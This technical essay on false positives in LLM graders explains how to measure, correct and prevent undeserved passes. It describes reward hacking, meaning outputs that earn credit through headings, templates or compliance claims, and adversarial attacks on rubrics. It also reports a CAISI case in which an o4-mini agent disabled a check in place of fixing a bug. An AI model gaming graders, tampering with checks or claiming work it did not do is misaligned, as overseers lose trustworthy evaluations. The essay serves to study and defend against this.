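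When two graders disagree about an output, at least one of them must be wrong, but reading only those outputs misses every one that both graders wrongly credited. Nagl describes a Polish study of an exam for appeals-board members, in which an LLM grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100, although the exam committee had failed all three with 8 to 37 points. If a second grader had also scored these judgments highly, a search for disagreements would not have flagged them.

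A reference panel can still find suspicious passes cheaply. Its members should come from different model families, preferably not those of the grader or the model that wrote the outputs. The developer can send the panel all the passes, then have people read a sample of those it rejects and a sample of those it accepts.

The accepted outputs matter because a panel of graders can share a bias. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM graders with clinicians on whether 50 medical answers were appropriately uncertain. All four graders were more permissive than the stricter of the clinicians. Combining the graders in a vote that counted ties as passes didn't bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. Requiring unanimity, or leaving out the grader from the same provider as the model under test, looked better, but 50 answers are too few to confirm that either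 helps.

### High agreement can coexist with this error

A grader's agreement with people depends heavily on which outputs they labelled, but developers often treat good agreement as a reason not to find or measure false positives. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders from nine providers with human labels on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers people preferred, but came 20th on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct.

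On MT-Bench, agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which is the paper's explanation, can't account for the whole gap. The paper puts chance agreement at about a third, and 85% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement figures exclude comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them, which probably explains much of the gap.

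Kappa is still the better figure to report, but it doesn't show which type of output a grader gets wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the grader that passed nearly every template had a kappa of 0.74, which most developers would find acceptable.

Repeating the test doesn't help find false positives, because a grader can make the same mistake every time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992. But when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with close to 50% for an unbiased grader. A grader that wrongly passed the heading "Solution" on every run would also have high reliability.

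Norman and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, reporting kappa, swapping the order of the answers, repeating the runs, using at least two benchmarks, and looking for position bias in any grader that seems very consistent. These checks are sensible, but none requires testing the grader on outputs with the content missing. The study measured bias towards position and length, so its evidence on surface content is indirect.

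Other reliability statistics can be even less informative about the grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that some researchers now calculate from a grader's verdicts. In one case KR-20 was 0.52, but this value mostly reflected the responses being graded, since a scorer that made no errors would have obtained the same value from them.

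A grader can also agree with people for the wrong reason. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, points out that a model can give a text the same label a person would by relying on something that tends to accompany the concept. A "Limitations" heading usually has a limitation under it, so a grader that looks only for the heading will usually be right. Deleting the limitation and keeping the heading tests which of the two the grader relies on.

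### Searching for suspicious outputs

Random sampling is inefficient when false positives are rare, so developers also search for them. The simplest method is a keyword search, which takes little effort but requires knowing what to look for. Wang and colleagues needed a second search when a different teacher prompt led their model to write outlines instead of assurances.

Few keyword searches are reported with an error rate. Advani checked a phrase search against 200 human labels, which suggest its accuracy is between about 87% and 95%. Accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms together, but a reader can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while a missed case stays in the data. Madnani and colleagues reported the two errors separately for their detector of essay boilerplate, and both were common. A detector like that is good enough for choosing which outputs to read, but not for failing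 them automatically.

A list of warning signs tells the grader what not to credit. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics revised partly in this way. For each criterion, one model wrote responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. A grader scored them, and another model decided whether each high-scoring response was an exploit, without seeing the score or the method of attack. The fool rate is the share of attempts that both scored highly and were judged exploits.

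Revising the criteria lowered the fool rate, the share of attacks that worked, from 46.4% to 36.0%. Some revisions added a warning that named something not to reward or gave an example of a false pass. Others split a criterion or limited when it applied, so the effect of the warnings alone is unknown. The fool rate could also include fluent answers with invented facts, so it is broader than a rate for surface content.

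The accuracy of the rate also depends on the model that identifies the exploits. If that model missed a fifth of them and raised no false alarms, a reported 36% would mean a true rate of 45%.

Roy and colleagues' method has a clear advantage over a fixed set of probes because the attacker reads the criterion and adapts to it. Their results also add to the evidence that agreement between graders is a poor guide to how exploitable a rubric is. Of the six rubric sources they compared, the one that produced the highest agreement was not the hardest to exploit.

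A separate LLM can search agents' transcripts for false positives. In November 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, described a tool for finding agents that had passed an evaluation without doing the intended task, mostly in tests graded by ordinary programs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, CAISI found five tasks out of 498 that o4-mini had passed with code that didn't properly fix the bug. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to stop a built-in check from failing, but it disabled the check instead.

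People at CAISI confirmed every success it reported, so false alarms aren't much of a concern. CAISI gives no error rate and warns that the tool may have missed cases, so the five cases are a minimum.

Reading a sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag would leave considerable uncertainty about how many false passes it missed. If people read 100 of the 493 unflagged transcripts and found no false passes, up to about 3% of the 493, or roughly 15, could still contain one. That is three times as many as the tool found. Planting known cases among the transcripts, such as completion claims with no action behind them, would measure the tool's miss rate more efficiently, at least for failures of that kind. It would also show whether the reviewer accepts the agent's claims, as Advani's graders sometimes did.

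### Correcting the score for the grader's errors

Once a developer knows how often the grader errs, the reported score can be corrected. Let $\theta$ be the share of outputs that deserve to pass. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of those that the grader passes, and FPR is the false-positive rate. The observed pass rate is then

$$p = \theta\,\text{TPR} + (1-\theta)\,\text{FPR}$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

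$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM graders. It works only if the grader is more likely to pass a good output than a bad one. The uncorrected score can be too high or too low. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, it is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when the true rate is above 75%.

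Suppose a model produces 100 outputs of three types, and its grader is good at rejecting ordinary failures but often passes templates.

| Type of output | Number | Pass rate | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| Ordinary failures | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Templates | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| All | 100 | 57.5% | 57.5 |

The true rate is 40%, and the observed rate is 57.5%. If the developer measured the grader's errors on a set with no templates in it, the FPR would be 5%, and the correction would give

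$$\frac{0.575 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.583$$

This moves the score slightly further from the truth. The actual FPR for these outputs is 19.5 passes out of 60 failures, or 32.5%, and using that rate gives

$$\frac{0.575 - 0.325}{0.95 - 0.325} = 0.40$$

So an error rate measured on one mix of outputs doesn't carry over to another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the resulting error. When the TPR is right and only the FPR is out of date, it is

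$$(1-\theta)\,\frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{actual}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{measured}}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{measured}}}$$

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.275 / 0.9, or 18.3 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 58.3% and 40%.

The correction still works when only the share of good answers changes. For example, if that share rises to 60% and half of the failures are still templates, the FPR stays at 32.5%. Lee and colleagues make this point, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed it by changing the share of good answers in the calibration set, the human-labelled outputs used to measure the grader's error rates. The average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The correction fails when the kinds of good and bad answers change. Training against a grader can change them, so a rate measured before training may be badly out of date by the end.

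### Comparing models with one set of error rates

The danger is greater when a developer compares two models. Suppose a rival model produces 50 good answers and 50 ordinary failures. Its observed rate is 50%, and the correction with an FPR of 5% also gives the correct rate of 50%. The same correction gives 58.3% for the model with only 40 good answers, which ranks it above the better model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. In biology, the difference between the TPR and the FPR varied greatly with the model being graded. For one grader, Mistral Large, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could give a confident result in the wrong direction.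 In mathematics, the grader's error rates were much more similar for the two models, and the corrections worked better.

Fiedler recommends measuring that difference for each model before sharing any error rates. A small difference also makes the corrected score less reliable, because the correction divides by it and so magnifies every other error. If the difference is only 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the measured FPR can move the corrected score by up to about 11 points.

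Error rates can also vary with the length of an agent's run. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an analysis of three graders of web agents. The graders passed 84% to 88% of successful attempts among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore score lower even if it succeeded equally often.

When researchers can't remeasure error rates for every group, they can state what they assumed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and stated that the rates hadn't been checked for comparisons between two human reviewers.

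### Reporting an interval

A corrected score has two sources of random error, the outputs in the test and the labelled outputs used to measure the grader. Lee and colleagues estimate its variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of graded outputs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of failing and good outputs that people have labelled. The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add a slight adjustment for small samples.

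The interval covers only random error, so it doesn't account for a change in the mix of outputs. The next table compares ways a developer could use 200 human labels on 10,000 outputs with the same proportions as the example. It omits the small-sample adjustment and assumes the human labels are all correct.

| Use of the 200 labels | Expected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with rates from 100 good answers and 100 ordinary failures | 58.3% | 55–62% |
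| Correct with rates from 100 good answers and 100 failures in the actual mix | 40% | 31–49% |
| Label 200 random outputs and ignore the grader | 40% | 33–47% |
| Label 100 random passes and 100 random fails | 40% | 34–46% |
| Label 150 random passes and 50 random fails | 40% | 35–45% |

The narrowest interval in the table is the only one that does not contain the true value. A reader who saw only the score and its interval would take it for the most precise result.

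The last two rows don't need the grader's error rates at all. About 66% of the sampled passes will turn out to be good, and so will about 5% of the sampled fails. Weighting these by the shares of outputs that passed and failed gives

$$0.575 \times 0.661 + 0.425 \times 0.047 = 0.40$$

Reading more passes than fails helps here because the passes include both good and bad outputs, whereas nearly all the fails deserved to fail. Ameur and colleagues generalize this method by making the chance that a person reads an output depend on how uncertain its true label is. In their partly simulated test with four agents, the correction formula was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Random human audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

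The correction formula can be less precise than using human labels alone, as the second and third rows show. Lee and colleagues' results imply that, when half of the outputs are good, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time before the formula gives a narrower interval than human labels alone. Other proportions require a better grader. None of the graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

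Before starting, a developer should also decide how many outputs to read. Stopping as soon as the interval looks convincing makes the result less reliable than the interval suggests. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every output, up to 3,000 outputs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. A type of interval designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but it was wider.

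## Changing the grader so that surface content earns nothing

Correcting a benchmark score doesn't change the individual verdicts, so it doesn't help a training run, which rewards each response separately. To stop surface content from earning a reward, a developer has to change the criteria, the grader or how verdicts are converted into a score. Most of these changes make grading stricter, so correct answers may start to fail, particularly if they are short or leave something implicit. Testing a change therefore requires measuring how many empty outputs still pass and how many good ones now fail, but few of the studies report both.

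### Rewriting criteria as acts or facts

Some criteria are so easy to meet that a stock sentence is enough. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a criterion from a medical rubric that a model can meet by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. The table shows the criterion and one way to reword it for the user with a sore neck.

| | Criterion | "Always consult a healthcare provider first." | "See a doctor if your fingers go numb." |
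|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action | Passes | Unclear |
| After | Names a symptom that should send this user to a doctor | Fails | Passes |

The new wording describes something a reader can check for in the response. A short answer can pass. A more specific version that required the word "numbness" would wrongly fail a response that warned about tingling.

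Rewording criteria doesn't have to make a rubric much longer. When Fan and Yoon's system revised criteria during training, the average description grew by four to six words across all criteria, including those it left unchanged.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the repair and do it before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, asks a language model for a rubric and then attacks it in rounds:

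1. An attacking model writes a response that is meant to satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The grader scores the response. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is there and matters.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric so that it catches the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the response now fails a criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

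The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the original criterion asked for a definition of convergence but did not state what a correct definition contains, so a wrong one passed. The revised criterion included the correct definition. Including the expected fact should also make a criterion harder to satisfy with a heading or an assurance, although the response in this example gave wrong information rather than none.

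The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly rose, so the gain didn't come from longer checklists.

The accuracy of the repaired rubrics depended on the attacking model writing real attacks. When it only described possible defects, accuracy fell to 71.7%, and on one set of difficult chat answers the repaired rubrics did worse than the originals (69.1% against 74.7%). Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that repairs aimed at unconfirmed defects can penalise valid responses. Rewriting would produce false negatives in this way, but the team didn't count them.

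Models trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but their lead over the best rival was never more than 1.6 points. Repairing the rubrics takes several rounds of model calls for every task, though the developer only has to do it once. Any mistake by the model that confirms defects ends up in the rubric.

None of these tests measured how often graders pass outputs that lack the required content. The most direct evidence that rewriting criteria reduces undeserved passes is still Roy and colleagues' test, in which deliberate attacks succeeded less often against revised criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' results showed that clear wording does little if the grader doesn't apply it. A model can also claim to have met a criterion, however carefully it is worded.

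### Requiring a quotation

If the grader has to copy out the words that meet a criterion, a program can check that the response contains them. Wang and colleagues did this when they regraded their imitation model's responses. The grader, Qwen3-32B, had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The team withdrew credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without providing one.

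The table applies those three rules to the criterion "names a limitation of the study", with invented quotations.

| Quotation from the grader | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| (none) | Credit withdrawn |
| "Limitations:" | Credit withdrawn |
| "Discuss one limitation of the study." | Credit withdrawn |
| "This report names a limitation." | Credit stays |
| "All of them came from one hospital." | Credit stays |

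The fourth quotation is a compliance claim. None of the rules removes it, because it is a full sentence and appears in the output. Only the grader can reject it, so the prompt also included an instruction not to give credit for claims alone.

The grader's new prompt accounts for about 96% of the fall in the imitation model's mean score, and the check on the quotations accounts for the rest. The prompt included both the demand for quotations and the warning about claims, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Having to find a quotation may have made the grader read more carefully, or the warning may account for nearly all of the prompt's effect. Either way, a developer who adds only the check on the quotations should expect little from it.

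For its main results the team used a more elaborate version with GPT-4o-mini. The response arrives with numbered lines, and the grader gives two verdicts on each criterion: whether an ordinary grader would pass it, and whether the response still supports it once shortcuts are set aside. The prompt describes five shortcuts:

- addressing the grader or mentioning the rubric
- vouching for the response's own quality
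- listing what an answer should contain without supplying it
- repeating the criterion's words without the substance
- padding

A program then checks that each quotation matches the cited line exactly, including capitals and punctuation.

Much of the prompt is meant to protect good answers. The grader must not penalise headings, ordinary mistakes, an outline that the response later fills in, or advice phrased as instructions when the user asked for advice. A boast in one sentence must not cancel credit for real content in another. The grader may withdraw a pass only if it has found a clear shortcut and is highly confident.

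For criteria about the whole response, such as its tone, no single line is enough evidence, so the grader is allowed to cite the whole response instead of quoting from it. But this exception also lets a misled grader pass a criterion without evidence.

A terse answer should pass a quotation check, because "n = 412" is as easy to quote as a full sentence. The check is riskier when the reader has to infer the answer or when its support is spread over several paragraphs. A good answer could also lose credit if the grader dropped a comma while copying. Wang and colleagues don't compare the new verdicts with human ones, so the false-negative rate is unknown.

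Quotations also make grading slower, because the grader has to write a quotation and an explanation for each criterion instead of a single word.

When grading an agent, the grader should have to quote a tool result rather than the agent's closing message, which proves only that the agent made the claim. Even a successful tool result can't show that the agent did everything the user asked.

### Scoring three things and taking the lowest

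Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, splits each verdict into three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the response fulfils the requirement, coverage measures whether the required information or action is present, and support measures whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. A criterion earns only as much credit as its weakest score allows:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

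The table gives invented scores for the criterion "states the sample size".

| Response | Satisfaction | Coverage | Support | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The study enrolled 412 adults." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The study enrolled 214 adults." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "This report states the sample size." (grader misled on satisfaction only) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "This report states the sample size." (grader misled on everything) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

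Scoring coverage separately gives the grader another chance to detect that the number is missing. But one model produces all three scores in one call, so errors in the scores probably occur together. If each score were wrongly high half the time and the errors were independent, an empty response would get full credit 12.5% of the time. If the errors always occurred together, it would get full credit 50% of the time.

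A good answer can also lose credit under this rule if any one of its three scores is wrongly low. If each score were wrongly low for 5% of good answers, independently, about 14% would lose credit. Terse answers are probably most at risk on the support score, because a grader may expect to see reasoning. The paper doesn't measure this.

MetaRubric has two further defences that don't depend on asking the grader better questions. One is a counterfactual copy of each prompt, with one relevant fact changed (such as the patient's age from 40 to 60) and its own version of the rubric. A general remark that suits both patients shouldn't meet a criterion that depends on age.

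The other is a small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, which answers multiple-choice questions using only the response. Training uses only questions that the reader gets wrong without the response. In the running example, a question could ask how many adults enrolled and offer 214, 380, 412 and 500. An assurance that the report states the sample size wouldn't help the reader choose. This seems a good defence against compliance claims, because the reader looks for a fact and doesn't judge the response's quality. A bare list of facts might still score well, though, and writing the questions requires a reference answer.

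The headline gains are large, but other methods achieved most of them without changing the grader. The table shows percent accuracy on PubMedQA. The third column gives the best result from three alternative training algorithms (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO), which change how the model learns from its rewards.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Best alternative algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
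| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

The test has 500 questions, so MetaRubric's lead over the best alternative is nine, one and six questions. These results don't involve the reader model, because PubMedQA already has definite answers and the researchers didn't write reader questions for it.

A more relevant comparison removes only the coverage and support checks. This lowered the score by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 2.59 on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays. Each figure comes from a single training run. Fan and Yoon don't report repeating their deletion test with the three-score grader, so there is no direct measurement of how much undeserved credit the minimum rule removes.

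### Retraining the grader on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues changed the grader itself. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM, and made new examples of failure:

1. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each one step by step.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it NO.
4. They added these to the original 160,000 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the whole set.

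A typical first sentence includes "we need to find the mode, median, and average of the donation amounts". This both restates the question and opens an answer, so the training covers two forms of surface content.

Multi-sub RM is a good comparison because it is the same 7B model trained without the truncated answers. The table shows what percentage of the ten content-free outputs each grader passed, its kappa with human verdicts, and its accuracy on VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, two human-labelled tests of grading with a reference answer.

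| Grader | Average passed | Highest for one output | Kappa | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 89.1 | 80.2 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 94.5 | 84.4 |
| Master-RM (32B) | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 95.2 | 86.8 |

Most of the drop came from ordinary training in grading, which lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, although a difference in prompts may explain part of that. Adding the truncated answers then removed about nine tenths of what was left. The larger Master-RM graded better than the smaller one on both VerifyBench tests but passed more empty outputs.

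The improvement extends to outputs the grader hadn't seen. The researchers checked that none of the ten test outputs appeared in the training set, and a comma or a Japanese heading doesn't resemble an opening sentence in English. But every test output was an entire answer without substance. The study doesn't cover claims of compliance or completion, or a long report with one empty field. Zhao and colleagues also leave for later work phrases at the end of an answer, such as remarks in which a model appears to check itself.

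They searched for text with a similar meaning to the known openers and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as the answer to 16.1% of the GSM8K questions. A developer could run the same search against a retrained grader to look for phrases that still work.

This remedy has the best evidence on false negatives. Training on the truncated answers barely changed the grader's agreement with people, and the 7B grader's accuracy fell by half a point on VerifyBench and rose by about two points on the harder version. The grader could still learn to reject short correct answers, because the first sentence of an answer is sometimes the whole answer and would be labelled NO. Asking GPT-4o-mini to work step by step makes this unlikely, but the paper describes no check for it. Testing the grader on correct one-line answers would show whether it rejects them.

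This training requires 20,000 short generations, one round of fine-tuning and a model whose weights the developer can change. Removing the question from the grading prompt takes less work, but it suits only mathematics. A rubric grader would also need different training examples. A natural choice would be responses with the required content for one criterion deleted, like those in Fan and Yoon's test, if people checked the edits.

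### Making criteria depend on one another

When a grader scores by weighted sum, a response can miss the most important criterion and recover the points by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the effect on medical answers. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a model trained on a weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the response should not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

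The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, which in urgent medical cases might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $\tilde{w}_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not. In practice the grader reads a description of the whole group and gives one verdict.

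If the two criteria for the report on 412 adults formed one group, an answer with only the sample size would score 0 instead of 0.6. Grouping them helps only if the grader detects that the limitation is missing. If it counts an empty "Limitations" heading as a limitation, the answer still scores 1.0.

Grouping reduces what an undeserved pass is worth, though it doesn't detect surface content. If the criteria are independent, raising the chance of meeting one of them increases the expected reward in proportion to the chance of meeting all the others in its group. With two other criteria, that chance is 9% if the model meets each of them 30% of the time, and 81% if it meets each 90% of the time. Easy points are therefore worth little until the model can meet the rest of the group. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues proposed, makes narrow gains unreliable by removing criteria at random,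 whereas grouping makes them depend on meeting the other criteria.

Each group's description also ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. Separate criteria that penalise known faults would serve a similar purpose, but Yang and colleagues point out that somebody has to write them. In ProRubric, a language model writes the failure clauses.

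The researchers tested the rewards before any training. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured by how many points each edit changed the reward.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
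| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase raised all three rewards by about one point, so the smallest changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, mentioning an item without saying anything about it earned 7.3 points. Grouping the same criteria removed those points, and ProRubric removed most of them. But deleting the key advice barely lowered any of the three rewards. This fits Fan and Yoon's deletion test and suggests that grouping does little to correct a grader that overlooks missing content.

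The next table shows how Qwen3-4B scored after training with each reward. The middle column shows scores on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training, and the last column shows scores on the kind of detailed rubric used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and the trained models' scores are averages of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Detailed rubric |
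|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Training on the weighted sum halved the score on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The way the verdicts are combined therefore matters, independently of how the criteria are worded or how long the answers are.

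The experiment gives less support to strict grouping. Asking the grader for one overall score on the unchanged list worked as well as ProRubric, and allowing partial credit within groups made no clear difference to the result. Partial credit also reduces the penalty from false negatives. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and a group has five criteria, a perfect answer would earn credit under strict grouping only about 77% of the time.

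ProRubric still left the model well below its starting point on the physicians' criteria. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can raise the total, and the trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The method needs about one extra model call per task before training, but the researchers didn't measure its effect on the cost of grading.

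### Checking the result by program

The surest way to avoid crediting an agent for merely claiming completion is to check what the agent changed. Scale AI's *Website Verifiers* describes three checks: a state check reads the website's database, a log check reads the record of the session, and a rubric check has a language model read the agent's response. In the T-shirt case, a state check would look up every pending T-shirt order and find the one the agent had left unchanged, whatever the agent said in its closing message.

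Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, compared grading by programs with grading by LLMs on office tasks at Scale AI. The table shows the main differences.

| | Program | LLM grader |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical copies of an output | The same score each time | 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175 |
| A correct result reached by an unexpected route | Often fails | Can pass |
| Layout and quality of reasoning | Can't judge | Can judge |
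| Something the grader can't see or has no check for | Passes by default | Often passes anyway |
| Use in training | Cheap | Slow and expensive |

Grading programs can also credit surface content. Some gave blank templates or unedited files more than 80% because they tested only whether a file existed or started from a generous baseline. Others matched strings, so they rewarded agents for copying the task wording into the document.

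A language model wrote 603 grading programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. Researchers then corrupted the most important number in the correct document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 caught the error, but their weighted averages lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

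A grading program that accepts a wrong value for the most important number would probably also accept a placeholder there. The remedy is to corrupt that number on purpose and check that the score falls. Shi and colleagues also recommend a hard gate, which fails the whole document if a core fact is wrong. Like ProRubric's groups, the gate stops easy points from making up for an essential failure.

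The opposite problem for LLM graders was missing input. One grader gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the text-extraction software had dropped the charts. The grader still passed the criteria about those charts, even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. Once a vision model could read the images, the memo scored 0.98. The grader also caught, in another output, a chart that showed a loss as a gain.

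State checks can reject successful work. In OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, an agent that schedules a meeting successfully but with a small timing difference can score zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. Programs that compare written answers can also be too rigid. In Zhao and colleagues' test on VerifyBench, a rule-based mathematics checker was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the 7B Master-RM. Some of that gap may arise because the benchmark includes multiple-choice and text answers.

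The team's solution uses programs to check counts, formats and other exact facts, and an LLM grader with complete input to judge the rest. The programs agreed with the LLM grader on 99.5% of the items the grader had passed. That figure excludes the items the grader had failed, and the tasks came from Scale AI's own training data, so independent tests would be useful.

Developers often can't read the database of somebody else's website. For those cases, Microsoft and Browserbase developed the Universal Verifier, an automated grader for browser agents. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* attributes its results partly to criteria that don't overlap and to separate scores for the process and the outcome. It reports a false-positive rate near zero, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two earlier graders. Browserbase sells tools for browser agents. A low false-positive rate is also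 useful only if the verifier passes most successful runs.

### Ranking the remedies by their evidence

The ranking gives most weight to direct measurements of undeserved credit, then to controlled comparisons, repeated runs and checks on good answers.

| Rank | Remedy | Reason for the rank | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retraining on truncated answers | Direct false-positive rates, unseen test outputs, a close control and human labels | Compliance claims and partly empty answers |
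| 2 | Combining criteria differently | The same criteria under different rewards, with three runs of each | Content that the grader doesn't notice is missing |
| 3 | State checks | A claim can't change a database, but tests show that programs often check too little | Anything without a check |
| 4 | Quotations and a warning about claims | A large effect on thousands of suspicious responses, but no human labels | Vague remarks, and claims about actions |
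| 5 | Rewriting criteria | Gains across several models, mostly on measures other than undeserved credit | A grader that misapplies a clear criterion |
| 6 | The minimum of three scores | Small gains from single runs, and no repeat of the deletion test | Errors that affect all three scores |

A low rank means a remedy has been weakly tested, but it may still work well. The ranking also doesn't determine which remedy suits a particular task. For an agent that books flights, a state check is the obvious choice, because a grader retrained on truncated answers still can't verify that the reservation exists.
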